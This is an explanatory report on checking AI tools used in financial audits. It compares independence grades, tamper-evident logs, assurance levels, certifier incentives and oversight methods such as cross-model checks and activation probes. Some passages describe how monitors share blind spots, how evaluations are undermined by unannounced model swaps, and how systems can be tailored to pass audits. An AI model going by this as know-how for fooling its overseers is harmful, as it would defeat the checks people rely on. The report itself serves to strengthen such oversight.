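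| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider of the logs |
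| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody afterwards, but the provider could have invented the record at the start |
| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component and no route to the data | Only someone who broke into the protected hardware |

An internal audit department that reports to the board doesn't quite fit this scale, because it belongs to the same organisation as the people it audits but has a separate reporting line. Ghanem and Al-Bander give internal audit a 1.

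Evidence reaches grade 2 when software computes a digital fingerprint of each record and an outside witness keeps a combined fingerprint of the whole log. If someone edits a record later, the fingerprints no longer match, but the provider can still write a false record to begin with. For grade 3, the system runs in a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the code that produced the record. The auditor then knows which code ran, though not whether its answer was right.

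The overall grade is the lowest of the three axis grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved favourable opinion needs to compromise the audit on only one axis. An auditor under the company's control may sign anything, an auditor that runs the same model as the audited system may share its blind spots, and altered records can support any conclusion. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore still get an overall grade of 0 if it ran the audited system's own model on that system's account of itself.

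If either side won't disclose its components, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. The disclosure has to describe what is actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of AI safeguards that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, so its name and version were misleading about what it did.

When the auditor is an AI agent, the same axis also covers the systems that produced the records. If a client's staff draft invoices with one model and the audit tool reads them with the same model, the audit scores 0 on that axis. An audit team could check this by asking the client which AI tools it uses to prepare contracts and invoices.

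### A duplicate invoice and an altered log

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to the purchasing agent that matches orders, invoices and delivery records. In one fault, a supplier's invoice arrives twice, the second time with different payee details, and the agent doesn't flag it. In another, a person with access to the system later edits the agent's log of exceptions. They then calculate the probability that an audit will find and report each fault:

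chance of reporting a fault once found × chance of finding it × 1 if the necessary evidence exists, or 0 if it doesn't

The estimates assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an outside firm 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party 100%. They give self-review no credit. The chance of finding a fault that the agent missed depends on what the auditor shares with the agent, and is 9.9% if they share everything. Internal auditors who use a second agent of the same model family and the provider's logs therefore have a 0.6 × 0.099, or 5.9%, chance of reporting the duplicate invoice.

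| Audit | Grades for control, shared components and evidence | Duplicate invoice reported | Altered log reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal audit, separate components, protected hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 60% | 60% |
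| Outside firm, separate components, protected hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 90% | 90% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 100% | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these parameters rather than measuring them, so the percentages are not detection rates for any real audit. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% if the internal team's reporting rate varies from 40% to 80% and the share of the second agent's misses that have a common cause with the first's varies from 80% to 95%. The model also leaves out whatever human auditors would find through their own tests.

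The differences between rows are more useful than the figures themselves. Replacing the internal team with an outside firm barely helps catch the duplicate invoice if the firm uses the same model family. Giving the internal team different technology helps much more, because in the model, auditors with separate components match the documents using a program with fixed rules that always finds the duplicate. A real program might miss it. If it looked for identical invoice numbers, a fraudster could defeat it by typing the letter O in place of a zero.

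The zeros for the altered log follow from the assumption that nobody can detect an edit unless an outsider holds a fingerprint of the original log, so they don't depend on the reporting rate or on how much the auditor shares with the agent. That assumption is reasonable if the log is the only evidence. In an audit of accounts, however, the bank's records and the supplier's statement might still reveal the duplicate payment, though they wouldn't show that someone had edited the log.

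### Whether the lowest grade should count

The table gives a reason to doubt the lowest-grade rule. Internal and outside audits with the same model family both have an overall grade of 0, yet the outside audit has a 90% chance of reporting the altered log and the internal audit has no chance. Detecting the edit depends on the witnessed log, so it doesn't matter that the auditor's model has the same blind spots. The rule describes what happens when an adversary can choose the weakest point, and it may be far too pessimistic about any one fault.

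Setting a minimum grade on every axis can also put two audits in the wrong order. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 for high-risk systems. In their model, an audit that just meets this minimum has a 45.8% chance of catching the type of fault it handles worst. An internal audit graded 1, 3 and 3 fails the minimum but has a 51.6% chance.

To test the rule more widely, they calculated the worst-case result for all 64 possible combinations of grades. Among pairs of combinations with different overall grades, the one with the higher grade had a better result 70.5% of the time, the same result 24.2% of the time and a worse one 5.4% of the time. Averaging the three grades would be more misleading than taking the lowest. When grades and results were put on a common scale, the average overstated the protection in 92.2% of combinations, while the lowest grade did so in 26.6%.

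Multiplying the grades overstated the protection in only 15.6% of cases and ranked the audits slightly better, but it understated the protection more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read and shows which axis needs attention. They concede that which rule looks best can depend on what is assumed about self-review. If a system that reviews itself reported 20% of the faults it found instead of none, the average would rank the audits better than the lowest grade does.

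The axes also have no common unit. Nobody has shown that a 2 for evidence protects as well as a 2 for control, and splitting one level into two would change overall grades without changing any audit. The model doesn't penalize false alarms, so an auditor who objected to every invoice would look perfect. Someone deciding whether to rely on an audit should therefore look at all three grades.

None of the grades shows whether the evidence is complete. Suppose a firm tests its contract tool five times, discards four failures and gives the reviewer a witnessed log of the fifth test. The log is genuine, but the reviewer can't tell from it that the tool may have passed by luck. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what its makers excluded. The firm could still lie about the exclusions, so a reviewer would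 do better to run the tests personally or have the witness record every test before it starts.

The only outside application so far is by a company that supplies verification technology and graded its own published records. It gave itself a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence, and acknowledges that this is a self-assessment. It also tested its detection instrument on 60 clean cases and reported no false alarms. By the formula for stress tests, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. The study did not involve AI audit agents, so it does not show how often two of them would miss the same fault.

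### What published AI audits leave out

Aircraft makers have long used dedicated audits to check that parts which work separately also work together. To find out how far AI audits do the same, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents from searches that ended in November 2024. Connections between an AI system's parts, or between the system and its surroundings, were a central concern in 58 of them.

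Davis and colleagues compared the 58 documents with three conditions taken from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a systematic process that follows a standard, and tests of the whole system. The documents met the last condition because the researchers had selected them for it. Most lacked an independent external auditor, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach. At most two (fewer than 5%) cited an established standard or certification.

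About two thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. There were more than 28 methods, which together assessed 33 qualities, from accuracy to fairness. A reader could not easily compare the results of two such audits, even if both auditors were honest and competent.

Some audits also claimed to examine a system but measured only the model inside it. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of software that classifies skin cancers. In the contract example, such an audit would test how well the language model reads clean text but miss the program that drops footnotes before the text reaches the model.

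The review probably makes AI auditing look less mature than it now is. It left out standards published by ISO and drew mainly on academic databases, so it may have missed much commercial practice. It also excluded work that uses AI only as an auditor's tool, so its percentages describe audits of AI systems, not the use of AI in financial audits.

### How much an outside audit can establish

An outside review of a system could mean three weeks of questions or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels for developers of the most advanced AI.

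| Level | Duration | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through an ordinary connection, plus some internal information | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, internal documents, staff and past incidents | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
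| 3, high | Several years | All models, processes and decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with physical inspections and tamper-evident records | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily. They admit that some professions would not count a level 1 review as an audit, because the reviewer takes many of the company's statements on trust.

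The levels are useful for audit tools too, although reviewing a contract tool should cost less because it is much narrower than a whole AI company. At the first level, an outsider might spend a few weeks running its own seeded contracts through the tool. At the second, the outsider would also repeat some of the firm's tests, interview auditors about how they use the scores, and confirm that the version it tested is the one in use.

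Checking which version of a model is in use is difficult in practice. A vendor replacing a model without telling an audit firm was hypothetical in the contract example, but Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators have had this problem. When their computers were overloaded, some providers switched to weaker versions of a model without telling the evaluators. Others updated a model during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results.

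Brundage and colleagues suggest that certificates should list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when those conditions change. This would be stricter than a certificate that lasts three years, but a firm would need software to detect the changes. It would also need a definition of a significant change, or any minor update might suspend the tool mid-audit.

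### Who pays the certifier

Most reviewers are paid by the organisation they review. Even if the fee doesn't depend on their findings, they may expect to lose the next contract if their report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into rubber-stamping, which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

Credit ratings are the best-known example from that crisis. Banks that turned mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate those securities, and could switch to another agency if they expected a better rating. The agencies gave their highest rating to many securities that they later downgraded sharply. Defenders can reply that the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices might fall nationwide. Payment from a different source would have weakened the agencies' incentive to keep using a model that pleased clients, though it would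 not have corrected a bad model.

Competition on price and speed can do similar damage without any dishonesty. Suppose one certifier tests a tool on ten random cases and another on 59, and each issues a certificate if the tool makes no mistakes. A tool that fails on 20% of cases has an 11% chance of passing the shorter test (0.8^10) and about two chances in a million of passing the longer one. If both certificates read only "passed", a firm has little reason to pay for 59 cases. A firm that hired three certifiers to run the ten-case test and published only the best result would have a 29% chance of getting this tool certified.

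Certifiers could discourage this by publishing the number and type of cases they used. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it has audited. They would bar auditors from relying heavily on revenue from one client.

Software that collects evidence and drafts compliance reports adds a risk, because a template can state that a control passed when nobody tested it. An overseer could ask for the original evidence behind ten randomly chosen tests. If a fifth of all the tests never took place, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 18% if only one in 50 never took place. Fabricated evidence could still pass this check, so the overseer would also need to repeat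 some of the tests.

An insurer, a regulator or a common industry fund could pay the auditor instead. Insurers have some reason to want accurate results because they pay when things go wrong. But an insurer can respond to a risky tool by raising the premium or excluding the tool from the policy, which wouldn't help readers of the accounts. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work and don't recommend any one of them.

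They also have an interest in the proposal. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company. Two people from that company contributed to the paper. People who could gain from payment by insurers therefore helped to make the case for it, though this doesn't make the case wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander say much the same of their own proposal, and advise readers to consider the incentives of anyone with an interest in the market for assurance.

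Auditors can depend on a company for access as well as payment. Outside evaluators of AI models often need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, and they may soften a report to avoid losing access to the next model. This would still be true if an insurer paid the whole fee, so the auditor would also need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

### Licensed verifiers

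According to Bodkin and colleagues, Hadfield and Clark (2026) want governments to require that private regulators verify AI developers' compliance. The government would license these regulators. Supporters argue that private organisations can hire technical experts and change their methods faster than a government department can, and that the state could revoke the licence of a regulator that did poor work.

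One objection is that developers would still look for the most lenient verifier if they could choose among several. A licence sets a minimum standard, but verifiers would have an incentive to stay just above it. The government could assign verifiers to developers, though this would reduce the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better than a public agency.

The scheme also depends on someone who can recognise poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could oversee auditors who are still paid by their clients, as the PCAOB does in financial auditing. But supervision has limits. The FRC inspects UK audit firms and still often finds fault with how they audit revenue.

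An overseer of AI auditors could plant faults to test verifiers, an advantage that inspectors of financial audits lack. It could give each licensed verifier several tools with known defects, mixed with sound ones, and count how many of each the verifier approved. A verifier that approved or rejected everything would soon lose its licence. The overseer would have to disguise the test tools well enough that verifiers didn't treat them with special care.

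Finding enough qualified people would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of advanced AI. If the law suddenly required many more audits, new firms might do them quickly and superficially, and small developers might abandon products because they couldn't afford an audit. A government could first require audits for the systems that could do the most harm, then extend the requirement as the number of competent auditors grew.

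Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* warns that audits can create false confidence and that developers may tailor their systems to the audit. Verifiers can make such tailoring harder by changing their test cases and keeping some secret. But a developer that fails a secret test can reasonably ask for proof that the test was fair, and the verifier can't fully prove this without revealing the cases. An overseer with access to the secret cases could settle such disputes.

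## The methods compared on the same faults and the same budget

A firm can combine independent review with any of the other five methods, but its money and auditors' time are limited, so it has to choose how much of each method to use. The methods differ most in when they act and which faults they can reveal.

| Method | When it acts | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Main cost | What it depends on |
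|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | During use | Wrong conclusions about items a person reads | Errors in items nobody reads | Half an hour per contract in the worked example | Reviewers with the time, skill and will to overrule the tool |
| Stress tests | Before use, and again after changes | Weaknesses on the kinds of case the testers include | Problems nobody thought of, and errors in a particular client's contracts | Experts' time to build cases with known answers | Test cases that resemble real ones |
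| Cross-checks between models | During use | Errors that one model makes and another doesn't | Errors the models share | Some computing, and time to read the extra flags | Models that make different mistakes |
| Anomaly detection | During use | Items, or changes in the tool's output, that look unusual | Errors that look normal | Time spent on false alarms | A good picture of what is normal, and a suitable threshold |
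| Certification by the firm | Before use, then at intervals | Faults in the prompts, the design and the audit method | Later changes, and misuse by audit teams | A central team's time, shared among many audits | Certifiers who are free to refuse |
| Independent review | Usually before use or after the signature | Faults the firm overlooked or preferred not to report | Anything the firm successfully conceals | Fees, and access to confidential material | Independence, access and expertise |

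Certification and independent review partly rely on the other methods, so a certificate is only as good as the tests behind it.

### Four hard cases

Several methods can catch an ordinary fault, such as a refund clause that the tool misreads, but the four cases below are harder to catch. The entries are judgements based on how each method works, not measured detection rates.

| Method | Instruction omits a type of risk | Vendor changes the model unannounced | Forged contract | Clause that occurs once in 10,000 contracts |
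|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Possibly, in contracts flagged for another reason | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if someone reads that contract |
| Stress tests | Only if testers draw up their own list of risks | Yes, if the firm reruns them during the audit | No | Only if a tester thinks of the clause |
| Cross-checks | Not if the models share a prompt | Possibly | Not if the models read the same copy | Possibly |
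| Anomaly detection | Possibly, from later returns or credit notes | Only if the output changes a lot | Possibly, from payments that don't fit the contract | Possibly |
| Certification | Likely | Not until the next test | No | Unlikely |
| Independent review | Likely, if it covers the prompts | Only if it checks the version in use | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Suppose the firm's prompt tells the tool to look for refunds, long terms and payments that depend on later events, but not for a retailer's right to return unsold goods. The tool can follow this prompt perfectly and still overlook every right of return. Certification is the most reliable safeguard against this gap because a specialist can compare the prompt with the accounting standard. Stress tests will miss the gap if the testers take their list of risks from the same prompt. Human reviewers might still discover it by luck. If 12 of the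 200 wrong contracts contain a right of return, and the tool flags three of those 12 for other reasons, the reviewers will see three examples.

When a model changes, its certificate goes out of date without anyone noticing. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that one-off audits can't keep pace with fast-changing AI systems, and propose collecting evidence continuously. A simple way to do this is to rerun the stress tests alongside each client's contracts.

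A second model from another vendor could also give a warning. If the change doubles the first model's miss rate to 20%, and the correlation between the two models' misses stays at 0.44, the errors that only the second model finds rise from about 10 to about 25. The firm would notice the increase only if it recorded the number at every client. Human reviewers would see slightly fewer flags.

None of the six methods reliably catches a forged contract. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 200* (2022), since replaced by *ISA (UK) 200* (2025), auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. They are not expected to be experts in authentication, but they must investigate if something looks wrong. Anomaly detection could give them a reason for doubt if it compared contracts with bank payments and found, for example, refunds to a customer whose contract doesn't allow any. Confirmation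 of the terms from the customer is better evidence, unless the customer is part of the fraud.

Suppose the rare clause appears in one contract and obliges the company to buy a machine back at a fixed price, so the "sale" may be a loan or a lease. Random sampling is nearly useless for this fault. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, 60 tests without a failure can support a conclusion that the failure rate is below 5%, but a random sample of 60 contracts has only a 0.6% chance of including the one with the clause. Auditors would have to read 9,500 contracts for a 95% chance of finding it.

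An anomaly detector that compares the wording of clauses might pick out a buy-back clause, but individually negotiated contracts contain many unique clauses, most of them harmless. A tester who thinks of buy-back clauses needs to plant only one example to find out whether the tool recognises them. A single contract is unlikely to make the accounts misleading unless it is large, so reading all the largest contracts is a better safeguard than any of these checks.

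### Two ways to halve the misses

The contract tool misses 20 of the 200 errors. A firm that wants to miss only about 10 could lower the tool's threshold, or add a second model of the same accuracy and test every contract that either model flags. The table uses the figures from the earlier sections and assumes the two models' false alarms are as strongly correlated as their misses.

| | Original tool | Lower threshold | Second model, ρ = 0.44 | Second model, ρ = 0.9 |
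|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 20 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,470 | 751 | 537 |
| Contracts to test | 670 | 1,660 | 941 | 719 |
| Reading time | 335 hours | 830 hours | 470 hours | 360 hours |
| Extra contracts read per extra error found | | 99 | 27 | 27 |

At a correlation of 0.44, the second model achieves the same result as the lower threshold and saves auditors about 360 hours. At 0.9, it finds only two more errors. Finding those two still takes auditors little time, but to halve its misses the firm would have to find eight more errors some other way.

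If the false alarms are less correlated than the misses, the second model looks worse. With a correlation of 0.9 for misses and zero for false alarms, auditors would read about 260 extra contracts for each extra error caught, far more than with the lower threshold. If the correlation for misses were 0.44 instead, they would read about 48, so the second model would still be the better choice.

Some evidence suggests that correlations can be well above 0.44. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, the second model would leave about 16 of the 200 errors undetected. This figure may not apply to contract review, because an unexpected event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

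Related models may overlap even more. Kim and colleagues found that one Meta text model and an image-reading model based on it gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. This is a reason to find out what a second tool is built on before buying it, although the figure doesn't measure the correlation between the models' misses.

Lowering the threshold avoids the problem of correlation, but the extra review work can be hard to predict. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a rule that accepts an answer if the model's confidence score is at least 0.9 and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. For one model, adjusting the scores lowered the highest from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. A firm should therefore count how many contracts lie close to a new threshold before adopting it.

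### The same extra hours spent in different ways

At a correlation of 0.44, testing the contracts that only the second model flags takes about 136 hours, which is enough time to read 271 contracts. The firm could use those hours in other ways.

| What auditors read | Extra errors they would expect to find |
|---|---|
| 271 unflagged contracts chosen at random | 0.6 |
| The 271 unflagged contracts with the highest scores | About 3 or more |
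| The 271 contracts that only the second model flags, if ρ = 0.44 | 10 |
| The 49 contracts that only the second model flags, if ρ = 0.9 | 2, in about 25 hours |
| All unflagged contracts with amendments or side letters, if there are 271 | 11 |

The last row relies on the stress test in the earlier example, which showed that the tool often misses terms split across documents. If 2,000 unflagged contracts had amendments or side letters, reading 271 of them at random would find only one or two errors. A stress test is therefore most useful when its result points to a small group of contracts.

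The random check finds the fewest errors, but it is the only option in the table that shows how common errors are among all the unflagged contracts. The table omits the cost of building the stress test. A firm with 50 clients can spread that cost over all of them, but it has to repeat the reading for each one.

The choice of method can't rest on budget alone. Under ISA (UK) 200, as the FRC published it in 2022, cost and difficulty do not by themselves justify omitting a procedure that has no alternative or accepting unpersuasive evidence.

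### The audit risk model

Auditors already have a way to think about several safeguards together, known as the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditors don't find it. Inherent risk is the chance that the misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditors' procedures also fail to find it.

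A second model or a human reviewer in the audit firm affects detection risk, not control risk. The FRC treats inherent and control risk as the company's own, because they exist whether or not anyone audits the accounts. A faulty audit tool makes the auditors less likely to notice what is wrong with the accounts, but it doesn't make the accounts worse.

The PCAOB splits detection risk into two parts. One is the risk that analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's revenue with last year's, fail to reveal a misstatement. The other is the risk that detailed tests of individual items then miss it too. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, assumes an inherent risk of 100%, and puts control risk at 50% and the risk for analytical procedures at 30%. The auditor can then accept a 33% risk that the detailed tests miss the misstatement, because 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33.

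These risks can be multiplied because each is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. The 33% is the chance that detailed tests miss a misstatement that has already got past the company's controls and the analytical procedures, rather than any misstatement.

A firm ignores this condition if it multiplies the ordinary failure rates of its AI controls. Suppose the contract tool misses 10% of errors, a second model misses 10%, and an anomaly detector misses 30%. As in the earlier example, all three read text without its footnotes, so they all miss the same six of the 200 errors, but their other misses are independent.

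| Control | Share of all errors missed | Share missed of the errors that got past the earlier controls |
|---|---|---|
| Contract tool | 10% | 10% |
| Second model | 10% | 35% |
| Anomaly detector | 30% | 90% |
| All three, multiplied | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The first column suggests that 0.6 of the 200 errors will escape all three controls. The correct figure is about 6.3, ten times as many. In general, if a share *c* of errors defeats every control, and the controls miss shares *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on of the remaining errors independently, the share that escapes is

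c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × …

Adding more controls that read the same text shrinks only the second term. Because *c* is 3%, at least six errors will go undetected however many such controls the firm adds. Fixing the text extractor would help more than adding a fourth control.

The conditional rates are harder to measure than the ordinary ones. If the tool misses 10 of 100 planted errors and the second model misses five of those 10, the second model's true conditional miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The firm would need to plant about 600 errors to test the second model on 60 that the tool missed.

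Neither regulator expects auditors to treat the model as an exact calculation. The PCAOB notes that the model leaves out some factors, and the FRC regards risk assessment as a matter of judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". An auditor can still use the model without numbers to consider whether two controls would fail for the same reason.

### Stronger testing in exchange for lighter review

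The FRC groups the ways to reduce deficient output into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. It allows a firm to do less of one if it does more of another. For example, a lighter review may be appropriate if a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. Firms may still need to do something in each category for every tool.

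In the board-minutes example, the tool omitted 5% of relevant matters and a careful reader overlooked a tenth of those. If a better tool omits only 1%, a reader who notices half of the omissions leaves the same 0.5% unnoticed:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005

To make this trade with confidence, the firm needs good evidence that the tool omits no more than 1% of relevant matters, which would take a random sample of about 299 relevant matters with no omissions. It also needs to know that the lighter review catches half of the omissions. If a later model change raises the omission rate back to 5%, 2.5% of relevant matters will go unnoticed under the lighter review, five times as many as under the careful one. The trade makes it more important for the firm to notice such changes.

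The FRC also accepts that a tool which makes mistakes may reduce audit risk overall. Suppose there is a 40% chance that revenue is materially misstated before the audit, and that the ordinary procedure would fail to detect this 20% of the time. Audit risk is then 8%. An AI procedure fails only 5% of the time when its output is sound but 50% of the time when its output is deficient, which happens in one audit in ten. Its overall failure rate is

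0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

and audit risk falls to 3.8%. The tool is better than the ordinary procedure as long as its output is deficient in fewer than a third of audits. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the FRC's claim is sound in principle. A firm that rejected every tool with known faults could end up with worse audits.

The main objection to this comparison is that firms rarely measure the quantities it needs, as the FRC's 2025 review of six firms showed. The problem extends beyond audit firms. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, reports that most organisations have a policy for AI but far fewer test whether it works. Internal auditors often find errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. Without measurements, a firm that wants to save time can assume that its tests are strong enough to justify a lighter review.

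Firms seldom know how often their staff miss errors in an ordinary sample, so defenders of the FRC's approach can fairly reply that auditors have always relied on judgement here. It also means that a firm lacks evidence about both the ordinary procedure and the AI tool. To get that evidence, a firm could give the same contracts with planted errors to a team using each method, then compare how many errors each team found and how long it took.

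The guidance also reflects the views of firms that stand to save time, as the FRC developed it through a working group that included representatives of eight audit firms. Their experience probably made the guidance more practical, but it sets no minimum amount of evidence for a lighter review, so inspectors may find it hard to show that a firm has cut its review too much.

### Studies that compare methods directly

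No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare all six methods, or to compare any of them on the same real audit of accounts. Lupo and colleagues compare 13 frameworks for AI assurance, but they rate how well each supports continuous monitoring, not how many faults it finds. A few experiments compare two or three methods on other tasks.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to estimate how often a model answers correctly. In the first, people check a random sample of its answers. In the second, another model acts as judge and marks a much larger number of answers, while people check enough of the judge's verdicts to correct for its errors.

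Let *q* be the share of answers the judge accepts, *s* the share of correct answers it accepts, and *α* (alpha) the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model's true accuracy *θ* (theta) is then

θ = (q − α)/(s − α)

If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and accepts 84% overall, the model's accuracy is (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. But *s* and *α* are themselves estimates from human checks. The smaller the gap between them, the more any error in those estimates distorts the result. For the same precision, the number of human checks needed without the judge, divided by the number needed with it, is at best

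θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²

In this example the ratio is about 0.65, so using the judge takes about 53% more human checks than working without it, even though 88% of its verdicts are right.

Each of eight models judged the other seven, which gave 56 pairs. Using the judge reduced the number of human checks in only six pairs on a set of 8,000 text questions, and in none on 1,000 questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as a plain random sample. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

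In the six favourable pairs, the judge became cheaper overall once a human check cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Half an hour of an auditor's time probably costs more than $21.55, so all six would save money in an audit if they performed equally well there. In the other 50 pairs, the judge would not be worthwhile by this measure at any price for human work. These results may overstate the judges' value because the calculation leaves out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to check.

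The experiment used multiple-choice questions and simulated the human checks from the answer key. It also covered only estimating an error rate. A judge that is poor for that purpose can still flag individual contracts that deserve a second look, as the second model does in the contract example.

Choi and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence, even when badly calibrated, can help in choosing which answers to check. They sorted GPT-5.5's answers into bands by confidence and drew 200 for checking. When they drew from each band in proportion to its size, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points. Drawing equal numbers from each band raised this error to 4.56 points. A simple random sample would be off by about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence improves the estimate slightly with proportional sampling but makes it worse when each band contributes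 equally.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compares several ways of choosing a fifth of AI models' answers for a person to review. Three small open models answered questions about figures in company filings, such as the percentage change in a cost. One of them, Qwen3-8B, got about 30% of its answers wrong on the main test.

| How the reviewer's answers are chosen | Share of all errors among them |
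|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| By the model's own judgement of whether its answer is right | 37% |
| By a combination of signals from the model's output | 38% |
| By a probe that reads the model's internal activity | 45% |

A probe is a simple program trained to predict errors from the numbers inside the model. If 1,000 answers contained about 300 errors, a reviewer who checked the 200 answers the probe ranked as most doubtful would see about 135 errors, compared with 60 in a random selection of 200. More than half of the errors would still go unread, and even with a perfect ranking the reviewer could see only 200 of the 300.

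Wang also ran the questions eight more times. For Qwen3-8B, about 17% of the answers varied between runs, and these contained about 38% of the errors. Repeated runs therefore did about as well as the other output signals, but required much more computing. Across the three models, 15% to 23% of the answers that stayed the same in all eight runs were wrong.

Like other methods that read a model's internal values, the probe won't work with many commercial models. It also became less accurate when Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another. An audit firm would need to train the probe on the firm's own kind of work, using answers the firm already knew to be right or wrong.

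The best method can also depend on how much people can review. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares a probe with a language-model judge on two sets of mathematics problems, each answered by three models. When people could review only 5% of answers, the probe found more errors in all six comparisons. At 10%, it still found more in all six, but two of the differences could have been due to chance. At 20%, its advantage had disappeared for two of the models on the easier set. A firm that changes its review budget should therefore compare the methods again.
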